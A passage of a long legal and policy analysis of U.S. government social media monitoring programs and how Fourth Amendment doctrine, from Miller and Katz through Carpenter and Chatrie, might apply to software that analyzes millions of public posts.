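During the 2020 protests over the police killing of George Floyd, analysts in DHS's Office of Intelligence and Analysis collected social media posts about unrest in Portland, Oregon, where protesters had repeatedly clashed with officers guarding the federal courthouse. The department justified this as protecting federal officers and buildings. But the office also circulated reports about tweets by two journalists, Benjamin Wittes and Mike Baker, who had published leaked DHS documents. After The Washington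 Post revealed this in July 2020, the acting secretary ordered the office to stop collecting information on journalists, and the department reassigned the office's head.

In 2021, a program run by the Postal Inspection Service, the Postal Service's police force, drew complaints from the political right. Yahoo News published a March 16 bulletin from the Internet Covert Operations Program, whose analysts had tracked online plans for protests on March 20 over lockdowns and other grievances. The posts they tracked included some from what they called "right-wing leaning" Parler and Telegram accounts. The analysts shared the bulletin with other law enforcement agencies, though they had no intelligence suggesting that the threats in the posts were genuine.

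The Postal Inspection Service said that the program protected postal workers and property by monitoring publicly available information. In March 2022, the Postal Service's inspector general found that some of the program's searches had exceeded the agency's legal authority because the keywords had no connection to the mail. The Inspection Service disagreed. Its narrow mission limited it in this case, since it had no general power to monitor the internet. That limit would matter less at an agency with a broader mission. In an undated presentation, the Department of Homeland Security acknowledged that it had no explicitly worded authority regarding social media, and said that each component's authority to use social media came from that component's mission.

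Those broader missions can include routine safety work. Customs and Border Protection, another DHS agency, monitors public posts for natural disasters and for threats to its staff and facilities, according to *New Privacy Impact Assessment from Homeland Security* (2019).

Police departments often buy alerts instead of searching posts themselves. Dataminr's software scans public posts and other sources and notifies customers about events such as fires, shootings and road closures, sometimes before anyone calls the police. A journalist obtained emails from the Los Angeles police under public records law and published them in 2025. The emails show that the company also sent alerts about dozens of pro-Palestinian protests in 2023 and 2024, including some alerts sent before the protests took place.

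Police have ordinary reasons to want to know about a march, such as managing traffic or keeping rival groups apart. An alert about an event also needs less personal information than a file on its organizers. The emails do not show what, if anything, the police did with most of the alerts.

### Official reviews of usefulness

Official reviews have mostly found weak evidence that these programs work, at least for screening immigrants.

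In February 2017, the DHS inspector general examined the department's early pilot programs for screening applicants' social media. DHS planned to use the results to build a larger program. The inspector general found that the pilots lacked criteria for measuring success, so DHS could not tell whether they had met their goals. In one pilot, USCIS concluded that the software it tried was not good enough for automated screening and that people were better at finding applicants' accounts.

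USCIS reported in a late 2016 briefing paper that even when other checks had marked applicants as possible security threats, their social media had provided no clear link to a security concern. In April 2021, the White House's regulatory office rejected a DHS plan to collect more social media account names because the department had not adequately shown that they would be useful. Documents the government released in 2023 show that intelligence officials had also found little or no value in collecting account names from visa applicants.

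Searches for threats were not much more useful. In 2021, the department's lawyers reviewed its social media work and found "information of limited value", including memes, exaggeration and protected political speech.

These reviews do not show how well a program would work today, because language models are much better than the 2016 software at matching accounts and reading context. But better software would not help if dangerous applicants post nothing revealing, which is the problem USCIS identified in its briefing. The inspector general's criticism still applies to any agency that expands a program without first deciding how to measure its results.

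Public posts contained real warnings before the January 6, 2021, attack on the U.S. Capitol, but DHS failed to identify the important ones and pass them on. The DHS inspector general reported in 2022 that intelligence staff had seen online threats, including talk of violence against lawmakers, but had issued no intelligence product about them before the attack. One analyst's draft went out two days after it. Some staff said they had become hesitant to report threats after criticism of their work in Portland.

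Monitoring public posts has had at least one clear success, although a private group did the monitoring. In November 2022, analysts at a Jewish security organization in New York noticed tweets threatening a synagogue and alerted law enforcement. Police arrested two men at Penn Station and recovered a gun. Government agencies may have similar successes that they keep secret to protect their methods. But agencies do not appear to have published, for any of the programs described here, how many people were flagged and how many of them turned out to be dangerous. Judging a program requires at least those two figures.

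### How much AI, and how many citizens

How much these programs rely on AI is still largely unknown. State Department officials spoke of AI-assisted reviews, but the court testimony described analysts working from lists. ICE asked for automated sentiment analysis, but its privacy assessment describes keyword searches. The EFF, a digital rights group that opposes "Catch and Revoke", also says the program's full scope remains unclear.

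ICE wrote in a purchasing document that much of the data it wanted to analyze might already exist online, but that tools from Penlink, a company that sells data and search tools, allowed analysis that "would not be feasible through manual searches alone" (quoted by the unions UAW, CWA and AFT). This shows that ICE values automation, but not that it uses language models to judge what people think.

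The number of citizens covered is just as hard to estimate. Visa checks target foreigners, but foreigners' accounts contain comments and photographs from American friends. Programs that search by topic, as ICE's and the Postal Service's did, cannot reliably exclude citizens because a post rarely shows its author's nationality. An agency could determine nationality by identifying each author, but it would then be investigating the citizens it should exclude.

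## What the law says about information shared with a company or with everyone

Someone who publishes a post online shares it with the platform that stores it and with everyone who can read it. The Fourth Amendment has a separate rule for each kind of sharing. The third-party doctrine covers what people give to a company, such as a bank, and the public exposure rule covers what they show to everyone. The public exposure rule is harder for the author of a public post to overcome.

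### Bank records and dialed numbers

The third-party doctrine rests largely on the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Miller* (1976). After a fire in January 1973, officials found a distillery and 175 gallons of untaxed whiskey in a Georgia warehouse rented to Mitch Miller. Treasury agents served subpoenas on Miller's two banks, which gave them copies of his checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. A subpoena orders someone to produce records and, unlike a warrant, does not need a judge's advance approval. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the court should exclude the evidence.

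The Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records because they belonged to the banks and he had voluntarily given the banks the information in them. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that a depositor "takes the risk" that the bank will pass the information to the government, even if the depositor trusted the bank to use it only for a limited purpose.

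In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), Justice Harry Blackmun applied the same reasoning to phone numbers. Police suspected Michael Lee Smith of robbing a Baltimore woman and then making threatening calls to her. Without a warrant, they had the phone company record the numbers he dialed, and hers was among them. Blackmun wrote that callers know the company needs these numbers to connect their calls and can keep a record of them, so they take the risk that it will tell the police. Smith conceded that he would have had no claim if a human operator had connected his calls, and the Court concluded that using automatic equipment instead did not change the result.

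That remark would give an agency only a weak defense of automated analysis of posts, because the phone company's equipment did an operator's work and the police were investigating one suspect. Powell also noted that *Miller* did not involve officials making wide-ranging inquiries into intimate matters at their own unreviewed discretion. A monitoring program looks more like that kind of inquiry than like the two subpoenas in *Miller* about one man's accounts.

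The dissenters in both cases doubted that people really choose to share such records. In *Miller*, Justice William Brennan quoted a California court, which said that nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account and that a person's bank records are a "virtual current biography". In *Smith*, Justice Potter Stewart, who had written *Katz*, objected that a list of dialed numbers could reveal the most intimate details of someone's life. Justice Thurgood Marshall thought it was pointless to speak of people assuming a risk when they had no realistic alternative. He argued that people who give a company information for one purpose need not expect the company to share it with others for another purpose.

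Arguments like these have since had some success. In *Carpenter* (2018) and *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court protected some location records even though companies held them. But these arguments do little for people who post publicly. Marshall objected to treating a limited disclosure as an unlimited one, and a public post is disclosed to everyone. The Brennan Center also concedes that people generally choose whether to join a platform and what to post there, which makes it harder to call the sharing involuntary.

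### What anyone could have seen

The public exposure rule comes from *Katz*, where Justice Stewart wrote that the Fourth Amendment does not protect what a person "knowingly exposes to the public". He added that it may protect what someone tries to keep private, even in a place open to the public. In two later cases, the Court applied the rule to people who had tried to hide something.

In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), a U.S. Supreme Court case, police received a tip that a man was growing marijuana in his backyard. Two fences, one ten feet high, blocked their view, so two officers flew over in a private plane at 1,000 feet and recognized the plants. The Court held, five to four, that this was not a search, because anyone flying over who glanced down could have seen the same thing. It considered the officers' purpose and their training in identifying marijuana irrelevant. Powell dissented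 this time. He complained that the majority relied only on the fact that the airspace is open to everyone, without explaining why that fact should deprive people of privacy in a fenced yard.

In *California v. Greenwood* (1988), police in Laguna Beach who suspected Greenwood of dealing drugs had the trash collector hand over the bags Greenwood had left at the curb. The U.S. Supreme Court held that this was not a search, partly because animals, children, scavengers and snoops could all get into bags on a public street. It added that Greenwood had put the bags there to give them to a third party, the collector, who could have let the police look through them. The Court thus used both rules. It also said that police cannot be expected to "avert their eyes" from evidence of crime that any member of the public could have observed.

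The public exposure rule fits public posts better than it fit either of these cases. Greenwood used opaque bags and Ciraolo put up fences, but someone who posts publicly has hidden nothing and usually wants readers.

This is why ending the third-party doctrine would not be enough to limit police access to public posts. If the Supreme Court overruled *Miller* and *Smith*, the police might need a warrant to get a user's records from a platform, but they could still read the user's public page, since that requires nothing from the company. The Brennan Center largely blames the third-party doctrine for courts' failure to limit government access to social media, but for public posts, the exposure rule alone would probably lead to the same result.

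### How courts have treated social media

Lower courts have mostly found cases about public posts easy to decide. Brian Mund, who surveyed the case law for the *Yale Journal of Law and Technology*, concluded that users have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their posts, according to Criminal Legal News.

An early example is *People v. Harris* (2012), a decision by Judge Matthew Sciarrino of New York City's criminal court. Police had arrested Malcolm Harris during an Occupy Wall Street march on the roadway of the Brooklyn Bridge. Prosecutors expected him to argue that officers had led the marchers onto the roadway, and they believed his tweets would contradict this. They demanded that Twitter hand over his account information and three and a half months of his tweets.

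Sciarrino had already ruled that Harris could not challenge the subpoena himself, comparing it to a subpoena for bank records, according to ZwillGen's *NY Judge Denies Request to Quash Twitter Records of OWS Protestor*. When Twitter objected on its own behalf, Sciarrino compared posting a tweet to screaming out of a window and ruled that Harris had no reasonable expectation of privacy in his tweets, but said the government would need a warrant for private messages.

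In *United States v. Meregildo* (2012), federal trial judge William Pauley considered posts that only a user's Facebook friends could see. Melvin Colon had written to his friends about past violence and had threatened rival gang members. One friend was cooperating with the government and let investigators view Colon's profile. Pauley wrote that the Fourth Amendment does not protect posts that users share with the public but might protect those with stricter settings. However, Colon's friends were free to do what they liked with his posts, including showing them to the government. Pauley added that the more friends Colon had, the more likely his posts were to be seen by someone he had not expected.

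Other courts have allowed police to pose as a friend. In 2018, Delaware's highest court heard the case of a man who had accepted a Facebook friend request from a detective with a fictitious profile. Justice Karen Valihura (2018) wrote that the Fourth Amendment did not protect the man's "mistaken trust". According to a summary by the privacy blogger Dissent (2018), *Posting things to Facebook is a waiver*, a federal court in Connecticut went further that year and held that a user gave up his expectation of privacy by posting at all, even with a friends-only setting.

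In *Commonwealth v. Carrasquillo* (2022), an opinion by Justice Frank Gaziano, Massachusetts' highest court refused to go that far. A Boston officer had used an undercover Snapchat account to befriend a user called "Frio Fresh". The officer later saw and recorded a video of someone holding what looked like a revolver. Police arrested Averyk Carrasquillo near a gym that appeared in another of his videos and found a revolver in his pocket.

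Carrasquillo argued that a private account should always be protected, while prosecutors argued that posting anything ends the expectation of privacy. The court rejected both rules and said judges must consider all the circumstances of each case. Gaziano wrote that people now share online much of what they once discussed in friends' homes, so government surveillance of social media risks discouraging private conversation and association.

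Carrasquillo still lost. He had testified that he was "not too sure" what his privacy settings were, according to Courthouse News Service's *Massachusetts high court expands social media privacy rights*. The Dorchester Reporter's *Court upholds seizure of gun a police officer first spotted on Snapchat* reports that he had also accepted a stranger with a nondescript username and a default picture, which the court treated as a failure to control access. The decision offers little to people who post to everyone, though it may help those who choose friends carefully.

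A more recent case from Wisconsin left the privacy question open. Snapchat reported that a video Michael Gasper had uploaded was child sexual abuse material, and an officer watched it without a warrant. In 2024, an appeals court held that Gasper had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the video, which he had uploaded in violation of Snapchat's terms of service, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *COA reverses suppression in state's appeal, holds no reasonable expectation of privacy* (2024). A rule based on such terms would let a company reduce its users' constitutional protection by rewriting its terms. In *Smith*, Blackmun similarly refused to let phone companies' billing practices decide what the Fourth Amendment covers. Wisconsin's Supreme Court also ruled against Gasper in January 2026, but on the ground that Snapchat, a private company, had found the video and the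 officer had only reviewed what it reported, according to Courthouse News Service.

The clearest defeat for police monitoring in these cases was over possible racial discrimination, not privacy. A Massachusetts gang unit had watched Snapchat users through an account with a "nonwhite" username and cartoon avatar, and all five people charged as a result were nonwhite. The state's highest court found that this raised a reasonable inference of racially motivated enforcement and sent the case back for more hearings, according to EPIC's *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Rules to Protect Against Discriminatory Social Media Surveillance*.

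### Posts that are only partly public

Posts that readers can see only after logging in are probably public for Fourth Amendment purposes. Sciarrino noted that anyone could join Twitter by accepting its terms. In *Ciraolo*, the Court treated a view as public even though people needed an aircraft to get it, and a free account is much easier to get than an aircraft.

Closed groups are harder to classify. A group of ten friends has a better claim to privacy than one with 50,000 members that admits anyone who asks. Under the approach in *Carrasquillo*, it would probably matter how carefully the group checks new members. Under *Meregildo*, even a careful group would have no protection against a member who shows its posts to the police. A closed group's main protection from a monitoring program is practical, because software cannot collect the posts until someone gives it access.

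How the law treats deleted posts depends largely on when the government gets them. If an agency copied a post while it was public, deleting the original does not make the copying a search. Harris's tweets were no longer public when prosecutors demanded them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NY judge, Twitter at odds over who owns your tweets* (2012). Sciarrino thought this made no difference because Harris had published them, and he pointed to websites that preserved deleted tweets.

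That reasoning is weaker if no public copy remains, because the police then need the company's help to see something an ordinary reader can't. The government would have to rely more on the third-party doctrine, so any new limits on that doctrine could matter. Posts designed to disappear may have an even stronger claim to protection. In *Carrasquillo*, the court compared a Snapchat post to a letter in disappearing ink, according to Courthouse News Service.

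A footnote in *Smith* offers an argument for visa applicants who make their accounts public on the State Department's instructions. Blackmun imagined the government announcing on television that it would enter any home without a warrant. People might then stop expecting privacy at home, but he wrote that courts would have to ask what expectation was legitimate, not just what people actually expected. An applicant could similarly argue that the government cannot order someone to expose an account and then rely on the exposure.

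The government could reply that nobody has to apply for a visa. Many applicants may not even have Fourth Amendment rights. In 1990, the Supreme Court held that the amendment did not apply to a search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. Applicants' American friends do have Fourth Amendment rights, and comments they wrote for a small audience may become public without their agreement. But a court that followed *Meregildo* would probably say they took the risk that a friend would expose their comments.

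Someone who posts under a pseudonym makes their words public but not their name. Police who ask the platform for the name are seeking a company's records, and a court may limit the request. According to the ACLU of Northern California's *This Ruling Protects Your Privacy on Social Media*, when campus police at UC Santa Barbara demanded detailed records on two activist Instagram accounts, a court held that the police had to meet a much higher standard because the users were exercising First Amendment rights.

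An agency may not need the platform's help to identify an author, however. The officer in *Carrasquillo* worked out who "Frio Fresh" was by watching his videos, and language models can now identify some authors from their writing. An author identified this way could argue that they never "knowingly" exposed their identity. The government could answer that the author exposed all the clues, and that the officers in *Ciraolo* were also allowed to use expertise that most people lack. Police1's *Anonymous does not mean private* describes a case in which a court sided with the government on a related point. The court held that the user of an anonymous network had exposed his IP address, a number that can help identify an internet connection, to everyone taking part.

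### Equal footing with any reader

One advantage of the public exposure rule is that officers can apply it, because they usually know before reading a page whether the public can see it. Under the approach in *Carrasquillo*, whether reading the page was lawful may depend on facts about the user that emerge only in court. The officer in that case recorded the video in May 2017, and the state's highest court did not approve his conduct until February 2022.

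The rule also treats the police like everyone else. The majority in *Greenwood* mentioned a tabloid reporter who took five bags of garbage from outside Secretary of State Henry Kissinger's home in 1975. Sciarrino imagined a man shouting an apology from his window for hitting a woman. A court could make a passerby testify about what the man said, and Sciarrino thought platforms like Twitter could be witnesses in the same way.

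Critics object that the comparison with an ordinary reader fails when software does the reading. No ordinary reader looks at a million accounts or reads everything a stranger has written in ten years. The Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2024) argued in a brief in a Massachusetts case that social media surveillance lets police carry out cheap, high-volume searches of whole communities without suspecting anyone in particular. Sharing individual posts also does not obviously expose what a machine can infer from all of them together, such as the writer's politics. Even California conceded in *Ciraolo* that aerial observation could become invasive if technology revealed things that neither police nor fellow citizens could otherwise perceive.

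The concession was not part of the Court's holding, and the government has good replies. Detectives constantly draw conclusions from facts that others overlook, and doing so has not generally turned lawful observation into a search. Private companies can buy the same software and run it on the same posts. Companies cannot arrest or deport anyone based on the results, but the test in *Ciraolo* depends on what the public could see, not on what the viewer can do with it.

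Still, the Supreme Court developed the rule in cases about individuals the police already suspected. Those cases strongly support letting an officer read any single public post without a warrant. A court that extended them to everything millions of people have published would have to assume that the collection is no more private than each post in it. Several Justices doubted that kind of assumption in *Jones*, the GPS tracking case.

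## Carpenter and Chatrie: protection for some shared records

The doubts in *Jones* led the Supreme Court to hold in *Carpenter* (2018) that people keep a Fourth Amendment interest in a phone company's records of where their phones have been. In *Chatrie* (2026), the Court extended the rule to location records held by Google. Both decisions limit the third-party doctrine of *Miller* and *Smith*. Some of the Court's reasons apply quite well to the mass analysis of public posts, but others plainly don't.

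### Seven days of phone records

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) began with a series of robberies around Detroit. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Carpenter v. U.S* (2018), police arrested four men, and one of them named possible accomplices and gave their phone numbers. Prosecutors then obtained court orders for Timothy Carpenter's phone records under the Stored Communications Act. These orders required less evidence than a warrant. One carrier produced records for 127 days and another for two days, which together contained 12,898 location points.

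These records, called cell-site location information, show which antenna a phone connected to and when. Each entry could only place Carpenter somewhere within an area of between one-eighth of a square mile and four square miles. But the carriers had recorded his location about 101 times a day, and prosecutors could argue that he was at the robberies.

The Court held, five to four, that obtaining the records was a search, for which police generally need a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts limited the holding to seven days or more of records, because one of the orders had asked for seven days. He left open whether obtaining fewer days of records would also be a search.

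Roberts gave several reasons for treating these records differently from Miller's checks and the numbers Smith dialed. The records reveal a great deal, because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. They cover almost everyone, since the country had 396 million cell phone accounts for 326 million people. Carriers kept them for up to five years, so police could cheaply trace the past movements of someone they had only just begun to suspect. People could hardly avoid creating them, because a phone connects to antennas without any action by its owner, and few people can manage without a phone. Roberts therefore thought customers had not "shared" the information with the carrier in the usual sense of the word.

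The decision also weakened the idea that people have no privacy in what they do in public. Carpenter made many of his trips on streets where anyone could have seen him, but the Court still accepted that he could expect privacy in "the whole of" his movements, because before digital tracking nobody could have recorded them all.

Roberts called the decision narrow. He wrote that the Court left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, did not question conventional tools such as security cameras, and did not consider techniques involving foreign affairs or national security. The last reservation could matter for State Department and DHS monitoring programs, which officials often defend on national security grounds.

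Some on the police side thought even a narrow ruling went too far. Lexipol's *Carpenter v. United States, S.Ct. (2018)* calls it unfair to describe such imprecise records as deeply revealing, because data that might place Carpenter at a liquor store might equally suggest that he was at a prayer meeting five blocks away.

### Carpenter in the lower courts

Roberts did not explain how judges should weigh these features, or whether a strong showing on one could make up for a weak showing on another. Tokson's *The Aftermath of Carpenter* examined all 857 federal and state judgments that applied the decision between June 2018 and March 2021.

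*The Aftermath of Carpenter v. United States* (Tokson 2022), a short account of the study, describes an emerging test that considers how revealing the data is, how much of it the government collected, and whether the person disclosed it voluntarily. This is discouraging for people who post publicly, because the test leaves out the falling cost of surveillance, one of their best arguments, and includes voluntary disclosure, one of the government's best.

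Tokson also found that lower courts had largely embraced *Carpenter*, with almost no open criticism. But courts decided cases on the good-faith exception at a "shockingly high rate," according to a passage quoted in *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts*. This is probably due in part to the period he studied, since police had gathered much of the evidence before *Carpenter* changed the rules. His count ends five years before *Chatrie*, which changed how courts must treat both quantity and voluntary disclosure, at least for location data.

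Law professor Orin Kerr, who wrote about the case in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Carpenter Adjustment* (2026) and in his book *The Digital Fourth Amendment*, offers a different method. According to *Fourth Amendment Anti-Theory*, a review of the book, Kerr would apply the rules for the physical world to digital data wherever possible, and adjust them only when a technology seriously upsets the old balance between police power and privacy. Under this method, an officer could read a public post without a warrant, just as they could read a notice on a wall. A court would have to decide whether software that reads a billion posts upsets the balance enough to justify a new rule.

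### From 19 phones to three names

On May 20, 2019, a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had footage of him apparently talking on a cell phone but could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data about phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. This warrant covered the area within 150 meters of the credit union.

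Google first supplied location data, without names, for the 19 users whose phones had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied two hours of data on each, including their movements outside the circle. The police then chose three, and Google named them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and left for a residential area immediately after it.

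The data came from Location History, a Google service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 meters, and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on. More than 500 million people had turned it on. Google received 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. Since July 2025, Google has stored this data on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants.

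The U.S. Supreme Court held, six to three, that the police had conducted a search. This was the Court's first ruling on geofence data, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reverse Warrants and the Fourth Amendment*. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for five justices, and Gorsuch agreed with the result for different reasons. Kagan left the Fourth Circuit appeals court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step.

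Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Sotomayor, would have ruled that at least the second and third steps were invalid because the warrant gave no criteria for choosing among the users. The officers first asked for more data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. Kerr (2026), in *Brief of Professor Orin S. Kerr as Amicus Curiae*, argued that the first step was probably valid and that the validity of the second was unclear.

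Jackson's objection would be a serious problem for ranking software if a court ever treated analyzing posts as a search. In the million-account example, no judge reviews the threshold that narrows the list to 10,089 accounts.

The day after *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court vacated two other geofence rulings, from Texas's highest criminal court and the Eleventh Circuit, and told both courts to reconsider, according to Mealey's *U.S. Supreme Court Vacates And Remands 2 Geofence Warrant Rulings* (2026). Law360's *Ex-Judge, Law Profs Urge 4th Circ. To Limit Digital Warrants* reports that a former federal magistrate judge and a group of law professors have urged the Fourth Circuit to find the warrant in *Chatrie* too broad. By October 20, 2026, the Fourth Circuit had scheduled argument in the case, according to Mealey's *4th Circuit Sets Argument In Remanded Geofence Warrant Case* (2026).

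### Why two hours was enough

The government mainly argued that obtaining two hours of location data is not a search because the data reveals too little about a person's life. It relied on a 1983 case in which the Court let officers use a radio beeper to help follow a car for several hours.

Kagan replied that a short period can reveal a lot. One trip to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally may be what a person wants to keep private, and Location History let police pick the place and time that interested them. She added that the Court had never limited the Fourth Amendment to intrusions that went too far. In *Katz*, for instance, the agents had recorded only 18 minutes of conversation.

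Kagan also thought that the length of the extract was the wrong measure. The government could draw on a database of everyone's movements, which she called a "virtual panopticon", and using hindsight to select the two most useful hours did not reduce that power. A grace period would also leave the police unsure what they were allowed to do. If six hours were exempt, she asked, could an officer request 6 a.m. to noon and then start again at 12:30?

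### What counts as sharing

The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location. A phone works without Location History, and only about a third of Google's account holders had turned it on. Kerr made a similar argument in his brief, although he agreed with Kagan that the short duration should not decide the case.

Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly prompted people to turn the service on and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record their location. She also wrote that nearly everything people do on a smartphone, including sending an email or saving a photo, requires some kind of opting in. She concluded that users had not shared their location with Google "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it."

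### Gorsuch's property theory and the dissents

Gorsuch would have asked whether the police searched something that belonged to Chatrie. The Fourth Amendment protects a person's "effects", which he read as covering most personal property. Chatrie could review, edit, export and delete his Location History, and Google had promised to protect it from unauthorized access. Gorsuch thought this made the data Chatrie's property, even though Google stored it, just as a driver who hands a valet the keys still owns the car. Many states treat computer data as property and punish people who copy it without permission.

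TeachPrivacy, a privacy scholar's blog, generally agrees with his critique of the third-party doctrine, which he called indefensible. But the *Katz* test, which he would replace, let the Court protect people from wiretapping and other surveillance that involves no trespass, as Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* argues.

Someone who posts publicly has part of what Gorsuch looked for, since she can usually edit or delete the post. But she has given up the right to exclude others, which he called the most treasured of an owner's rights. His approach could protect an account that its owner has closed to strangers, and possibly posts that an agency reaches by getting around a platform's technical barriers. It would also keep an agency from avoiding the Fourth Amendment by hiring a contractor, because Gorsuch noted that a private party working for the government can conduct a search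 too.

In his dissent, Alito accepted, for the sake of argument, that *Carpenter* was good law. He thought it rested on the fact that the records covered a long period, were comprehensive, and were created without any real choice. He thought Chatrie's case was weaker on all three points because the request covered two hours and centered on a public place, and Chatrie had turned on an optional service. Barrett joined this part of the dissent and wrote separately that she had "no quarrel" with *Carpenter* but that Chatrie had voluntarily disclosed data about his public movements.

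Alito also asked why phone locations should get more protection than bank records, which can reveal donations to a church or payments to a psychiatrist. He doubted that the majority could limit its rule to location, and predicted that the warrant requirement might soon reach "all forms of digital surveillance". He gave Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo transactions as examples of what could come next. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, whose lawyers worked on Chatrie's case, sees the same possibility more favorably and has told defense counsel that the ruling gives them new arguments against a range of surveillance technologies.

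### The same features in a million public accounts

Applied to the million-account example, with its 1,000 public posts per account, the features the Court relied on point in different directions.

| Feature | Phone location records | The million public accounts | Whom it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revealing content | Visits to homes, doctors and political offices | Opinions and friendships, plus traits that software infers | Authors |
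| Depth | About 101 positions a day in *Carpenter*, 720 in *Chatrie* | 1,000 posts per person, often over several years | Authors who post a lot |
| Breadth | Nearly everyone with a phone, or every user of a service | A million people, almost none of them suspects | Authors |
| Cheapness | The "click of a button" | About 10 cents or less to classify an account's posts, against $140 of staff time | Authors |
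| Inescapable collection | The phone or app creates records in the background | The author writes and publishes each post | Government |
| Real sharing | Users did not want a company to see their movements | Authors usually want readers | Government |

The ease of government surveillance may favor the claims of people who post publicly even more than it favored Carpenter's or Chatrie's. Police who wanted location records had to go through a company, and in Chatrie's case Google made them shorten their list. An agency may be able to collect public posts without any company's agreement.

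Depth gives more mixed support for protection. A person who writes 1,000 posts in five years publishes about one every two days, which is a very thin record of movements compared with the one in Carpenter. But posts can reveal what the person thinks, which a list of antennas can't. The number of posts also varies enormously between people. Someone with 20,000 posts has a much stronger claim than someone with ten, so a rule based on depth would protect some accounts and not others. Officers would need to know where the line was before they started collecting, which was the problem Kagan saw in the government's grace period.

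The breadth of the collection supports protecting the posts, because the agency has no reason to suspect most of the people who wrote them. Still, a person can avoid the collection by not posting in public, whereas Roberts was worried about records that covered practically everyone.

The government's best reply is that people choose to post. A user could try to answer with Kagan's remarks about Google's prompts. Some platforms make new accounts public unless the user changes a setting, and an app may attach a location to a photo without making that obvious. Details exposed this way look more like Location History than a deliberate statement. A court could sensibly treat them differently from the words of a post, but it would have to explain why a detail visible to every reader is private from the police.

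Kagan's definition of sharing makes it very hard to claim protection for the words of a public post. She compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people store with a company for their own use. A search query is similar. Some state courts have considered keyword warrants, in which police ask a search company to identify the people who searched for a certain term. Those people gave their words to a company to get an answer, while someone who publishes the same question on an open forum is asking strangers to read it.

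Kagan's refusal to count hours also gives limited support to the argument that reading many public posts is a search. She was considering records that she thought the Fourth Amendment protected from the first minute, so even a short extract was protected. A single public post has no such protection. Anyone who accepts that police may read one post, but argues that reading 1,000 is a search, must draw a line between the two. The government could then ask questions like Kagan's, such as whether 50 posts would be too many and whether a second agency would get its own 50.

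The panopticon argument is more useful to people who post publicly, because it concerns the government's power over a whole database rather than how much data it retrieves. An agency that stores a billion posts by a million people can look back through any one person's posts whenever it takes an interest in them, even if it reads only a few. But Google's database was closed to the public, while the agency's holds posts that anyone may read, though hardly anyone else would gather them all. To accept the argument, a court would have to decide that the rarity of such a collection matters more than the public's right to read each post.

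It is hard to find five votes on the present Court for protecting public posts from mass analysis. Alito and Barrett thought even Chatrie had disclosed his location voluntarily. Thomas joined only Alito's objections to deciding the case, but he had dissented in *Carpenter*. Gorsuch would look for a right to exclude others, which someone who posts publicly has given up. The other five justices might be open to the argument about mass collection, but they joined an opinion that defines sharing as wanting someone to see the information. None of them has decided a case about mass analysis of posts, so this is only a guess based on what they wrote about phones.

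### Facts the author never posted

People who post online have a better argument about inferred facts, because publishing a post does not necessarily publish everything that software can work out from it. The commuter who complained about a "hook turn" wanted people to read the complaint but never told them that it came from Melbourne. People who write about health or sports may not want anyone to know their politics. In Kagan's terms, they have not truly shared the conclusions that software draws from their posts.

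The location cases also depended on inference. The concern in Carpenter's case was that police could deduce his religion, friends and medical problems from where he went, even though his records did not contain that information. The government argued, much as Lexipol did later, that the records were too imprecise to place him anywhere in particular without further deduction. Roberts answered that the need for an inference does not stop something from being a search, a point he took from *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which police used a thermal imager to detect heat from a house.

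*Kyllo* offers an analogy, though it is weaker than it sounds. The Court did not let police use a special device to learn what was going on inside a house from heat that escaped into the open air, where anyone may stand. Someone who posts online could say that posts give off information in a similar way. But *Kyllo* concerned a home, which gets the strongest protection, and a device that the general public did not use, while anyone can give a language model a stranger's posts and ask where the stranger lives.

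The government could also rely on *Chatrie*, where Kagan wrote that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds". She meant that police cannot excuse an intrusion by pointing to its harmless results. By the same principle, a post's author could not turn a lawful reading into a search by pointing to a sensitive result. *Carpenter* adds that inference cannot excuse the way police obtained the records, but it does not establish that drawing an inference from lawfully obtained posts is itself a search.

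Alito also argued that nobody owns the historical facts of where they were, so if Chatrie had written a private memoir, the police could have asked its proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union. By the same reasoning, nobody owns the fact that they belong to a church or vote for a party.

Some inferred facts resemble the protected records more than others. A guess at someone's home city reveals much less than a week of phone data. Inferring someone's religion is more intrusive, but *Chatrie* formally covers only location, and the inference may be wrong. The closest match would be a dated list of places that software reconstructs from photo backgrounds, mentions of local events and post times. For a person who posts constantly, such a list could include the same visits to clinics, churches and rallies that police would need a warrant to get from Google.

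A judge might see that as a way around *Chatrie*, particularly if an agency used the software because it lacked grounds for a warrant. The government would answer that every clue was public and that a patient detective could have made the same list. But the list would exist only after software combined hundreds of posts, and neither *Carpenter* nor *Chatrie* decided whether combining public information can itself be a search.

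## When many lawful observations add up to a search

Police may watch a car pass or read a public post without a warrant. Under the mosaic theory, enough observations like these can amount to a search, because the combined record reveals things that no single observation does. If courts applied the theory to public posts, an agency might need a warrant to compile a person's posts even though it could read each one without a warrant. A separate question is whether an agency conducts a search when it uses software to analyze posts it already holds lawfully.

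### From a beeper to four weeks of GPS

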